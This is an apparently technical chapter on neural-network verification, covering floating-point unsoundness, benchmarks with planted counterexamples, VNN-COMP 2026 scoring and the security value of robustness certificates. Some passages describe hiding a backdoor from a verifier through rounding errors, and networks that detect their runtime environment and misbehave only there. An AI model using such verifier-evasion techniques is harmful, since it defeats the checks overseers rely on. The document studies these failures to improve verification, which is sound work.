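Many verification algorithms treat a network as a function on real numbers, with exact arithmetic. Computers round. A 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, so just above 16,777,216 it can represent only even whole numbers. Take a network with one input x and

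margin = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216.

In exact arithmetic the margin equals x. If x ranges from 0.5 to 1, the margin is at least 0.5 and robustness is easy to prove. In 32-bit arithmetic, x + 16,777,216 rounds to 16,777,216, so the margin is 0 and the network fails on every input that the proof covers.

Trained networks rarely contain such large constants, but a tiny rounding error is enough when the margin is close to 0. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed this on ordinary trained image classifiers in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They adjusted images until a complete verifier could only just prove robustness, then searched nearby and found adversarial examples that the network misclassifies when its arithmetic is rounded. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

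In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) exploited rounding errors to design networks whose true robustness differed radically from what the verifier computed. They also used this method to hide a backdoor, a trigger that makes a network misbehave, and the verifier missed it completely. Rounding can thus hide a counterexample from a verifier, much as gradient masking hides one from an attack. Very small changes to the weights defeated the rounding attack, but Zombori and colleagues expected that others were possible.

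A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. In the one-input example, a verifier that rounds this way with 32-bit numbers gets a margin between 0 and 2 and correctly reports no proof. With 64-bit numbers, it gets a margin between 0.5 and 1 and reports a proof, but the proved claim is true only of the exact function and false of the 32-bit network.

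### Differences between the verified and the deployed network

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) study this gap in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if they contain the output that the deployed program computes. Using the same precision as the deployed program does not guarantee practical soundness, because the order of operations also affects the result. A node that adds 1, 16,777,216 and −16,777,216 from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic returns 0, but it returns 1 if it adds the last two numbers first. Different processors and software libraries use different orders, and on some systems the order varies between runs.

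Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and misbehave only in a chosen environment. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They argue that practical soundness would require much more computation, because the bounds would have to hold for every way the deployed program might round.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* specifies that the organisers run every counterexample in one environment, version 1.26.0 of ONNX Runtime (a program for running networks) on an ordinary processor. This makes their decisions repeatable, but a counterexample very close to the boundary might fail in another environment.

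Some differences are much larger than rounding. The vision-transformer benchmark replaces one type of normalisation layer with another and uses only two or three layers. The object-detection benchmark replaces the main part of the YOLOv2 detector with a much smaller network. A proof about a simplified network does not apply to the full-size original.

### Planting counterexamples to find bugs

Verifiers are complicated programs, and an ordinary benchmark may not reveal a bug. If one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, nobody knows whether the proof is right. Several groups have therefore built benchmarks whose answers are known in advance.

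In SAT ReLU, the benchmark of 3-SAT puzzles, each network has two outputs. The first reaches 1 when the input satisfies every clause, and the second is positive whenever an input value lies strictly between 0 and 1. A counterexample must therefore have a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0. Rounding can disqualify a correct solution by making the second output even slightly positive.

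*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) hid counterexamples in trained networks. For each chosen input, the researchers picked a random point near the edge of the perturbation set and a wrong label for it. They trained the network on the sum of two losses. One pushed the network to give the wrong label at that point, but only by a small margin, because a larger margin made the counterexample easier for attacks to find. The other, an adversarial training loss, removed counterexamples that an attack could find elsewhere. Correcting the network at one of these other points often made it wrong at another, so the training reused points from the 300 most recent rounds.

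The researchers kept a counterexample only if AutoAttack and a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps both failed to find one in the same perturbation set. They had planned 260 counterexamples across 26 small networks, and 206 remained. In two networks they examined more closely, the hidden counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified point. They also included inputs without planted counterexamples so that a developer could not assume every property was false.

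The tests exposed false proofs by three verifiers:

- **α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT** gave false proofs on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of values with its mean. In one network with nine hidden counterexamples, both tools reported all nine properties as proved when they split on ReLUs. When they split on inputs instead, α,β-CROWN gave six false proofs and NeuralSAT three.
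- **Marabou's 2023 version** gave false proofs for all ten hidden counterexamples in a network with a curved activation function, and for 19 of 20 in two vision transformers. Its developers suspected the connection to an external solver, but the exact cause remains unknown.

The average-pooling faults in both tools came from a shared library, auto_LiRPA, which assumed that neighbouring patches never overlap. When they did overlap, the library computed wrong bounds without warning. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weaker evidence if they share code. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, though neither supported the transformers.

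### Building networks that are robust by construction

Planted counterexamples reveal false proofs. To reveal false alarms, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, did the reverse and built networks that are robust by design. One of their constructions uses pairs of ReLUs. With a single input x between −1 and 1, a pair could look like this:

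z₁ = 0.1 + x
z₂ = 0.1 − x
r = the larger of ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂)

Since z₁ + z₂ is always 0.2, at least one of them is 0.1 or more, so r is too. If the correct class scores r and every other class scores 0, the network is robust. But each ReLU can return 0, so a verifier that bounds them separately can show only that r is at least 0, which doesn't prove robustness.

The full construction uses up to 128 pairs, each with its own weighted sum of the inputs, and the correct class receives the lowest r among the pairs. The network is still robust because every r is positive. It can use ordinary ReLUs, since the larger of a and b equals b + ReLU(a − b). The two ReLUs in a pair cannot both be inactive, so each pair has up to three combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, and ten pairs have up to 59,049. The designer can therefore make the problem much harder by adding pairs, without changing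 the answer. PyRAT proved all 14 instances of this type, α,β-CROWN proved 13, NeuralSAT six and Marabou two.

Troxell and colleagues' benchmark, VeriStress-GT, had 225 instances in this study, all labelled robust. Marabou wrongly reported five as not robust, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one. Many of these errors came from numerical tolerances. Some networks were tested at 99.9% of the distance to their nearest counterexample, where a tool that tolerates small violations can count a correct answer as a failure.

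Some labels are less certain than others. For 22 polynomial networks, the construction guarantees only that one known point on the boundary between the classes lies outside the perturbation set. The researchers searched numerically for other boundary points from 50 random starting points, but this search could miss one. The labels of 31 other instances depend on an optimisation solver, which also rounds numbers in its calculations.

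In a separate test, Troxell and colleagues set the distance slightly too large, so that a counterexample had to exist. This exposed a more dangerous bug in a verifier they do not name. For each query, the verifier checked each wrong class in turn but returned only the last result. If an image could be mistaken for a 3 but not for a 9, and 9 came last, the verifier could report a proof. The bug affected only one optional step, and the developers have since fixed it.

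These benchmarks can reveal a bug only if they contain the feature that triggers it. Without overlapping patches, SoundnessBench would have missed the fault in auto_LiRPA. A verifier that passes every test may still be unsound on a type of layer the benchmarks don't include.

### How the competition treats wrong answers

VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct answer and subtracts 150 for a wrong one, so one error cancels 15 correct answers. But a false proof loses no points unless another tool finds a counterexample. If the chance of that is below 1 in 16, a tool that answers "proved" without justification gains points on average.

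SobolBox's "unsat" answers are not proofs, but they can still earn points. On the image-generation benchmark, SobolBox received two penalties but earned points for nine reported proofs. α,β-CROWN proved only eight of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12 others, so SobolBox earned points for the one property that α,β-CROWN had left undecided.

The organisers tightened the rules for counterexamples in 2026. In earlier years, a counterexample could violate the specification's limits slightly, to allow for rounding. This meant one tool could correctly prove the original property while another found a "counterexample" to the relaxed version, and both answers could count as correct.

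Under the new rules, a counterexample's input must meet its limits exactly. If the output computed by ONNX Runtime also satisfies the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct and overrides any claim of a proof. If the output misses the specification by at most 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still receives full points, but other tools lose no points for reporting a proof.

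For example, the two-input network is robust at epsilon = 1.24999, where its lowest margin is 0.00002. The rule protects correct proofs, so a tool that proved the property would receive full points. But a tool that wrongly submitted the point (1.24999, 0) as a counterexample would also receive full points, because it would be off by only 0.00002.

The regular track produced these counts of incorrect results or missing counterexamples:

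| Tool | Count | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 in sentence classification |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 in sentence classification, 8 in SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 in sentence classification, 4 in three other benchmarks |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 in image distortions, 3 in ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
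| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had no penalties. The number of false proofs cannot be determined from the penalty counts, because a tool is also penalized if it reports a counterexample but fails to supply a valid one. Agate's developer says that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. The figures fit this explanation, since Agate had 661 penalties in sentence classification, where the two leading tools each found 662 counterexamples.

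Penalties can outweigh many correct answers. NeuralSAT answered 963 of the 1,080 sentence-classification instances correctly, which would have earned about 89 of the benchmark's 100 points, but its 86 penalties reduced its score to zero. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN gave 59 correct answers and Vibecheck 53, yet Vibecheck scored higher because α,β-CROWN had one penalty.

SoundnessBench also became a better test in 2026. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, every property in the previous year's version was false, so a developer who knew this could have avoided penalties by never reporting a proof. In 2026, five tools each proved 14 of the 60 properties. The organisers are considering scoring tools against the known answers instead of relying on another tool to find the counterexample.

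### Two hundred proofs that nobody can confirm

The vision-transformer benchmark had no known answers to check the tools' results against. ACT was credited with proving all 200 properties, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN, 111 for Vibecheck and 70 for PyRAT. No tool found a counterexample, so none was penalized. ACT received the full 100 points and α,β-CROWN received 61.5.

The score cannot show whether ACT's additional proofs are right. The properties may all be true, since the designers had filtered out most images with known counterexamples, and in that case ACT has a better method for these networks. But a tool that printed "unsat" for every instance without analysing anything would have received the same score.

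Other evidence is inconclusive. In 2023 Marabou also reported proofs for every instance of a vision-transformer benchmark, and the organisers later found that its results were unsound because of a problem with an external solver. Such an error can therefore go unnoticed at first, but Marabou is a different program, so its error is not evidence about ACT. ACT's developers describe a built-in check that runs the network on sample inputs and compares the results with the computed bounds. This check can catch an error only if one of the samples reveals it.

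It is also unclear whether ACT's ten penalties elsewhere were for false proofs. On the image-distortion benchmark, ACT proved 64 properties, as many as the leading tools, and found one of the eight counterexamples. Its seven penalties there were therefore for the other seven false properties. ACT may have reported false proofs for them, or found counterexamples and failed to write them down correctly.

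One valid counterexample would show that ACT is unsound on this benchmark. Another useful test would be running ACT on the two transformers from the original SoundnessBench, which contain 20 hidden counterexamples. The 2026 version had no transformers, and ACT did not enter it. If ACT gave no false proofs on those 20, its results would be more credible, but only checking the proofs themselves would confirm them.

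### Proof logs

A verifier can make such a check possible by writing down its reasoning, so that a smaller program can go through it. For the two-input example at epsilon = 1, the log would list the three cases from branch and bound, with a short calculation for each. When x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the first ReLU returns 0, and the upper line for the second gives

h₂ ≤ ½x₁ − ½x₂ + 1.

Following the log, the checker multiplies each of the limits x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 1 by ½ and adds them to this line. The result is h₂ ≤ 2, so the margin is at least 0.5. The checker confirms this sum, does the same for the other two cases, and checks that the three cases cover the whole square. It doesn't have to reproduce how the verifier chose its splits or multipliers, which is usually the part that takes the most computation.

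*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added proof logs to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. On the ACAS Xu networks, Marabou produced a log in almost all cases, with little extra running time. Zhou and colleagues object that this approach is tied to one verifier and cannot test most others. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2026) addresses this by defining a common format, based on the tree of active and inactive ReLUs, so that one checker can serve several tools.

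The main drawback is the size of the proof. The checker must examine every case, and Reluplex's proofs of ACAS Xu property 1 needed more than 30,000 splits each on average. A checker that uses exact fractions avoids rounding errors but runs more slowly. A log can also be correct for the exact function without accounting for rounding in the deployed network. The competition does not yet require proof logs, though its organisers call this a long-term goal.

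### A certifier with its own proof

Another approach is to prove that the certifying program is correct, so that its results need no separate log. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) did this in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, writing their certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs about a program's behaviour.

The certifier uses the same formula as networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit K, so an input with margin m gets a certified L2 distance of m / (√2·K). This is safe only if K is not underestimated. Tobler and colleagues found that earlier implementations could produce false certificates, partly because many of them estimate K with power iteration, which repeatedly applies a layer's weights to a vector and measures how much they stretch it. The measured stretch can approach the true maximum but never exceeds it, so stopping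 early gives a value too low. If the true K is 1 and the estimate is 0.9, a margin of 0.5 appears to certify a distance of 0.39 instead of the correct 0.35. The verified certifier instead computes a value guaranteed to be at least as large as the true K.

A Lipschitz certifier is much simpler than a tool such as α,β-CROWN, so fully proving the certifier correct is more practical, but the certifier can prove much less about a network. It gives useful results mainly for networks trained to have a small K, and it cannot check properties such as the turn advice in ACAS Xu. The correctness proof also covers only the certifier, not the separate software that runs the network. If that software rounds a score the wrong way, the certifier starts from the wrong margin.

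## Choosing a benchmark and reading its score

A benchmark score is easy to misread, even if every proof behind it is correct. RobustBench ranks trained networks by how often attacks fail on them. Tables of certified accuracy also rank networks, but by how often a verifier finds a proof. VNN-COMP ranks verifiers and uses networks only to test them.

| | RobustBench | Certified-accuracy tables | VNN-COMP 2026 |
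|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers enter | A trained network | A trained network, often to represent a training method | A verifier |
| What stays fixed | Test images, distances and attacks | Usually the images and distances, but not the verifier | Networks, specifications, time limits and the price of the hardware |
| Perturbation sets | L-infinity 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 4/255 on ImageNet; L2 0.5 on CIFAR-10 | Often L-infinity 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 1/255 on TinyImageNet; L2 for smoothing | Different for each benchmark |
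| Time allowed | AutoAttack's fixed settings determine the effort | Varies, for example 1,000 seconds per image | Set for each instance, usually up to six hours per benchmark |
| What raises the score | Images on which every attack fails | Images with a proof | Proofs and counterexamples |
| Undecided cases | Count as robust | Count as not robust | Earn no points |

### What RobustBench covers

RobustBench has results for more than 120 networks. Its maintainers restrict entries so that a standard attack gives a reasonably reliable result. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain in *RobustBench* that a network must generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and produce its answer without running an optimisation loop. Networks that break these rules often mask their gradients without becoming more robust.

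The ban on randomness also excludes randomized smoothing, although Croce and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing offers real guarantees. Deterministic networks from certified training are allowed, and the CIFAR-10 leaderboard includes one from 2019. But the ranking depends on attacks, so a certificate doesn't improve a network's rank.

A network's score can fall after publication because anyone may submit a stronger attack, including an adaptive one, and the maintainers want to show the lowest robust accuracy found.

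The project's tutorial also shows why the number of images matters. On 50 CIFAR-10 images, ordinary PGD reduces one network's accuracy to 58%, and two of AutoAttack's four attacks reduce it to 52%. The leaderboard lists the same network at 59.53% against all four attacks. The stronger test produced the higher figure because 50 images are a small sample, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The standard evaluation uses 10,000 images, which reduces the standard error to about half a point.

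Researchers most often report the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, according to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021). Those results may not carry over to other kinds of image change. When Croce and colleagues tested networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog, one with ordinary training classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Across all the corruptions in that dataset, however, adversarial training helps on average.

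RobustBench has separate leaderboards for such corruptions. They measure accuracy on a fixed collection of altered images, with no search for the worst change, so there is no perturbation set to attack or verify.

### What the 24 regular benchmarks test

VNN-COMP's benchmarks come from the research community, and the tool developers vote on them. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half the participants vote for it. In 2026, six other benchmarks received at least one vote and formed the extended track.

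Developers can therefore propose benchmarks that suit their own tools. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, but there is little sign that this decided the result. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on each of the other 17 and lost a total of 56 points on those seven.

The table below sorts the benchmarks by what they test. A benchmark is a verifier test if its networks exist mainly to test or compare verifiers. Among the others, a perturbation benchmark is one whose specification allows changes to a single example and requires roughly the same answer. The rest have no attacker. An asterisk marks an unclear case.

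| Type | Benchmarks | Number | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded changes to a classifier's or detector's input | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, VGG-16, vision transformers, hard-to-verify certified networks, CORA, traffic signs, YOLO, malware* | 9 | 1,125 |
| Other kinds of perturbation | Sentence classification, camera motion, sheared digits, image generation* | 4 | 1,273 |
| No attacker | ACAS Xu, cersyve, Lyapunov, computer systems, aircraft taxiing, power grids* | 6 | 601 |
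| Verifier tests | SAT ReLU, SoundnessBench, Relusplitter, two-level lattices* | 4 | 312 |
| Mixed | Component lifetime | 1 | 62 |

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists the malware benchmark's application and networks but does not describe its specifications, so our classification of it is a guess. The image-generation networks receive a requested distance to a vehicle and four numbers that control the scene. Their specification requires the distance predicted from the generated image to stay close to the requested distance, so we could also classify it as ordinary correctness. The power-grid inputs form a box around a known example, but the outputs must obey engineering limits rather than stay the same. The lattice networks are random, with two inputs and a random limit on the output. We would classify them as having no attacker if we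 ignored why their designer made them.

Real-world perturbations still have to be expressed as sets of numbers. For the sentence benchmark, the designers reworded sentences and added character-level and word-level changes. They used a language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing all the variants of a sentence. A proof covers the whole box, including points that may correspond to no sentence, but another rewording could fall outside it.

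For the camera-motion benchmark, the designers calculated the lowest and highest value each pixel can take as a camera moves. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties, but these cover only very small movements, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees.

The aircraft-taxiing benchmark concerns an approximation rather than safe driving. Its designers had replaced a controller f with simple linear models, and the specification requires

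Ax + b + lower allowance ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + upper allowance

throughout the region where each model applies. A proof lets engineers analyse the linear models in place of the network, but they still need to show that those models keep the aircraft on the taxiway.

### Where the two fields' benchmarks overlap

Both fields use CIFAR and ImageNet images, L-infinity distances and networks trained with PGD. The vision-transformer benchmark is the most similar to RobustBench, because both of its networks classify CIFAR-10 images and were trained mainly with adversarial training.

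VNN-COMP's networks are still very different from RobustBench's. The two transformers have 59.78% and 62.21% standard accuracy, while every adversarially trained network in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 L-infinity table has at least 79.84%. VNN-COMP also tests the transformers at a distance of 1/255, one eighth of RobustBench's. The leading RobustBench entries include large networks such as WideResNet-94-16 for CIFAR-10 and Swin-L for ImageNet, neither of which appears in VNN-COMP's benchmarks.

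RobustBench has no controllers, database components or power-grid models. The Lyapunov benchmark's network has 275 parameters, and its specification involves no class labels, so robust accuracy is undefined for it.

### Why "80% solved" does not mean "80% robust"

α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the CIFAR-100 instances and 80% of the traffic-sign instances in 2026:

| Benchmark | Instances | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
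|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

α,β-CROWN proved most of the CIFAR-100 properties and disproved most of the traffic-sign properties, but its scores on the two benchmarks look identical. VNN-COMP gives proofs and counterexamples the same credit because finding either is an equally useful test of a verifier.

The 127 proofs do not give a certified accuracy of 63.5% on CIFAR-100, because the benchmark's images were selected. The designers removed images that plain CROWN could prove robust. They kept some images with adversarial examples, about 18% of the set, to catch unsound verifiers. The benchmark dates from 2022, and the image benchmarks in that year's competition left out images that the network misclassified (König, 2025, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*).

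A made-up network with 1,000 test images shows how much this kind of selection can matter:

| Images | Number | Kept for the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| The network misclassifies them | 300 | 0 |
| An attack breaks them | 300 | 30 |
| A simple bound proves them | 250 | 0 |
| Neither method settles them | 150 | 150 |

Suppose a verifier proves 100 of the 150 hard cases and finds all 30 counterexamples. It has solved 130 of 180 instances, or 72%, but the network's certified accuracy is (250 + 100)/1,000, or 35%, and its true robust accuracy is at most 40%.

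For each network in his benchmark of hard-to-verify networks, Kaulen instead picked two properties that α,β-CROWN had decided within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that it had failed to decide in 1,000 seconds. Timeouts therefore make up 30% of the benchmark, compared with 5% of all 60,000 properties he had tested. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 63% of the benchmark, although it had decided 95% of the full set under a longer time limit.

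Proofs and counterexamples can add up to more than the number of instances. In the extended track's cruise-control benchmark, which had 50 instances, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and PyRAT for 17 counterexamples. At least one instance must have counted as both proved and disproved, which the rules permit when a counterexample misses the specification by a tiny amount.

### How the competition adds up its scores

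The best tool on each benchmark always receives 100 points, so a tool can score 100 without solving every instance. Every benchmark has the same weight regardless of size, so one more correct answer is worth 8.3 points on *cersyve*, which has 12 instances, but only 0.09 points on sentence classification, which has 1,080.

The total score favors tools that support many kinds of network, so a tool can solve more instances than another and still rank below it. Bright solved 2,048 instances and NNV solved 1,991, but NNV finished two places higher because it had results on 19 benchmarks and Bright had results on only 11. For someone who needs to verify just one kind of network, results on the relevant benchmark are more useful than the total score.

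Totals from different years are not comparable either. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that year's regular track had 16 benchmarks, so the maximum score was 1,600 points. In 2026 the maximum was 2,400. The organisers also considered another scoring method for 2025, which would have swapped the places of NNV and nnenum. They have since suggested adding benchmarks to track progress from year to year.

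Developers may adjust their tools' settings for each benchmark. VNN-COMP requires benchmark designers to generate instances from a random seed, which makes it harder to tune a tool to individual answers. A tool running with its default settings may still perform worse on an unfamiliar network.

### Whether one verifier is enough

König studied that situation by running eight complete verifiers with default settings on 79 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using 100 images per network and giving each verifier an hour per image. The table covers the three verifiers that used GPUs, on 2,500 instances per dataset, all from ReLU networks at an L-infinity distance of 0.012. "Only this tool" counts instances that neither of the other two solved.

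| Tool | MNIST solved | Only this tool | CIFAR-10 solved | Only this tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 0 | 1,828 | 7 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 18 | 1,639 | 20 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 8 | 2,332 | 250 |
| At least one of the three | 2,308 | – | 2,364 | – |

Running the other two tools alongside α,β-CROWN would have solved 61 more MNIST instances and 536 more CIFAR-10 instances than α,β-CROWN alone. Part of this gain was due to software problems rather than weaker proof methods, since α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB returned errors on some CIFAR-10 networks.

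The "only this tool" column can also undervalue a tool. α,β-CROWN solved the most MNIST instances but has a zero in that column, because at least one other tool also solved each of them. König therefore also calculated the Shapley value, which is the number of instances a tool adds when it joins a group of tools, averaged over every order in which the tools could join. On MNIST, the Shapley value was 966 for α,β-CROWN, 903 for MN-BaB and 440 for BaDNB.

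Combining verifiers can solve more instances without extra computing time. Neurify and VeriNet, which both ran on CPUs, solved 915 and 841 CIFAR-10 instances with an hour each. With half an hour each, they would have solved 963 between them.

König found less variety among the GPU tools in the 2022 competition, where α,β-CROWN led almost everywhere. He thinks this is most likely because the competition used only 17 networks for its image-robustness tests. Marabou, which ran without a GPU, still solved 36 instances that no other competitor solved.

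α,β-CROWN won again in 2025 and 2026, but a first place does not show whether other tools solved different instances. The 2026 totals do put a limit on what the others could add. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, including every instance on 13 benchmarks, so all the other tools together could add at most 209, or 6%. Vibecheck found one more counterexample on TinyImageNet, and ACT has credit for 77 more transformer proofs, though these remain unconfirmed.

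The tools in third and fourth place differ more clearly. PyRAT proved 163 of the computer-systems properties and NeuralSAT proved 121, so PyRAT proved at least 42 that NeuralSAT did not. On TinyImageNet, NeuralSAT proved 100 properties and PyRAT proved 75, so NeuralSAT proved at least 25 that PyRAT did not.

Verifiers therefore still complemented one another in the 2026 competition, but adding a second tool to α,β-CROWN would help little on these benchmarks. König's results suggest that a second tool could help more on networks for which nobody has tuned the first.

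### Matching a claim to a benchmark

1. **Write the claim as a specification.** Name the network, the allowed inputs and the required outputs. If the claim concerns average accuracy in fog, a set of foggy images is enough, and neither an attack nor a proof is necessary.
2. **For resistance to known attacks, use RobustBench.** Compare networks on the same images, distance measure and epsilon. Then try an adaptive attack, since the score is only an upper limit on robust accuracy.
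3. **For a guarantee, use certified accuracy.** Check the epsilon, the number of images, the verifier and its time limit. For randomized smoothing, also check that the deployed system will use the vote.
4. **To choose a verifier, use individual VNN-COMP benchmarks.** Look for similar layers, a similar number of inputs and the same type of property. Read proofs and counterexamples separately, then run the best two or three tools on the actual network.
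5. **If no benchmark fits, test the actual network against its own specification.** This will often be necessary for controllers and other specialised systems, where a good score on someone else's network is very weak evidence.

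## Judging what a certificate says about security

Certified accuracy describes one network, one distance limit and one set of test images. Someone who runs a system under attack has a broader question: whether an attacker can make it fail. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates do not yet settle this question and may even harm security by giving users false confidence. They object that a wrong answer can also be certified, that certificates can help an attacker, and that they cover only the chosen distance limit.

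### Certificates for wrong answers

A certificate can apply to a wrong answer, as the network that labels every image "3" shows. Cullen and colleagues point out that an input an attacker has already changed can therefore get a certificate too. In the two-input example, suppose an attacker moves the input from (0, 0) to (2, 0). The margin there is −1.5, and the wrong class wins at every point less than an L-infinity distance of 0.75 away. A verifier that checks whether the network's answer stays the same will certify this wrong answer. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, which researchers can identify in tests because they know the correct labels, but a deployed system has no labels to compare with.

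If we know the attacker's limit, a certificate can give reliable information, contrary to Cullen and colleagues' conclusion that only the absence of one does. When the attacker can move an input x by at most epsilon, x is within epsilon of the received input x′. So if the network gives the same answer everywhere within epsilon of x′, it would have given that answer to x. The certificate then shows that the attacker did not change the answer, though the answer may have been wrong from the start. The certificate at (2, 0) does not show this, because the attacker moved the input by 2 and the certificate covers less than 0.75.

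### Whether certificates help attackers

An attacker can use a certificate to narrow the search for adversarial examples. In the example, linear relaxation proves robustness at (0, 0) for every L-infinity distance below 0.833, so an attacker who knows this can start searching at 0.833. Cullen and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that certificates can guide attacks, and recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

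Keeping a certificate secret would not help much against a white-box attacker, who can compute it independently. It might slow down a black-box attacker, but any adversarial example the attacker finds still lies outside the certified set, so the guarantee remains true. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the certificate.

### Certificates for the wrong distance

An attacker may measure changes differently from the defender. Cullen and colleagues give a formula for how much of a certificate survives this. For an input with d numbers, a certificate for L_p distances up to r also covers L_q distances up to

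min(1, d^(1/q − 1/p)) · r.

An L2 certificate of radius r guarantees an L-infinity radius of only r/√d, where d is the number of input dimensions, and this factor of 1/√d limits smoothing on large images. An L-infinity certificate of 0.1 covers L2 distances only up to 0.1, because changing a single pixel by 0.11 leaves the certified set.

This objection is correct. Developers can partly address it by computing certificates for several distances, but users would still have to interpret the numbers. Cullen and colleagues point out that a radius of 2 means little to someone who does not know how far apart the images in the dataset are, since that radius might include every image in one dataset and none in another.

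### What a certificate settles

These objections concern how people use certificates, and none of them makes a valid certificate false. Researchers broke one published defence after another because the evidence for each was only that the attacks tried against it had failed. A sound certificate guarantees that no future attack can find a counterexample inside the certified set, so an attacker has to make a larger change, make a different kind of change, or attack another part of the system.

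Cullen and colleagues consider the reply that any such improvement helps security. They answer that words like "guaranteed" may lead users to neglect other protection, and they warn of "security theater". They compare this to differential privacy, a method that adds noise to protect personal data, where a formal guarantee can turn into advertising. The risk is plausible, but they do not measure what users of certified classifiers believe.

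A certificate is most useful as one step in a longer argument. Suppose a network has a certificate at an L-infinity distance of 2/255. To conclude that its answer is right, we also need to know that no pixel can change by more than 2/255, that the original answer was right, and that the deployed program behaves like the verified network. For measurement errors, a sensor's data sheet may supply a limit on pixel changes, but a website that accepts uploaded images cannot force attackers to keep their changes small.

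### Threats outside small distances

Moving a handwritten digit one pixel to the right can turn black pixels white, which gives an L-infinity distance of 1. The digit looks the same, but the shifted image lies outside any useful L-infinity certificate. Certificates for other kinds of change need their own description of what an attacker may do:

| Threat | Certificates | What the guarantee depends on |
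|---|---|---|
| A patch covering part of an image | Yes | A limit on the patch's size |
| Rotation, shearing or camera movement | Yes, over limited ranges | A model of how the pixels change |
| Altered training data | Yes | A limit on the number of altered examples |
| Stickers, lighting and other physical changes | Only for simplified versions | A model of the object, the light and the camera |
| Any input the attacker likes | No general method | A formal definition of the right answer for every input |

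Patch certificates can use simple counting. In a method that Levine and Feizi published in 2020, a classifier processes one narrow strip of the image at a time, and the results are combined by vote. For example, an image 32 pixels wide can have 32 overlapping strips, each four pixels wide, that wrap around at the edge. A patch five pixels wide touches at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 strips. It can switch at most eight votes from the leading class to another, so it cannot change the prediction if the lead is more than 16 votes. This holds whatever the patch contains, including changes far too large for an L-infinity certificate.

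The same counting works for training data. A developer divides the data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes the answer with the most votes. Changing k examples affects at most k models, so a lead of 2k + 1 votes guarantees that the answer stays the same. If 70 of 100 models vote for one answer and 20 for the runner-up, changing any 24 examples cannot change the result.

This argument fails for text generation because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) explains that a certificate for the tenth token assumes the first nine are unchanged. If altered training data changes the third token, the certificate no longer applies. Requiring every token to stay the same would also be too strict, since a refusal can begin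 with a different word and still be a refusal.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes a benchmark for shearing, which slants an image sideways. The benchmark connects a generator, which turns a clean digit and a few control numbers into a sheared digit, to a classifier, which labels the result. The verifier checks a ball of control numbers instead of a ball of pixels. This allows large pixel changes that look natural, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and real slanted handwriting may look different.

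### Why text has no agreed small distance

A slight change in brightness rarely changes what a picture shows, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. If a review classifier labels "the film was good" as positive and has a certificate against every one-word change to that sentence, it must also label "the film was bad" as positive, so meeting the specification requires a mistake. A paraphrase, on the other hand, may change every word and keep the meaning.

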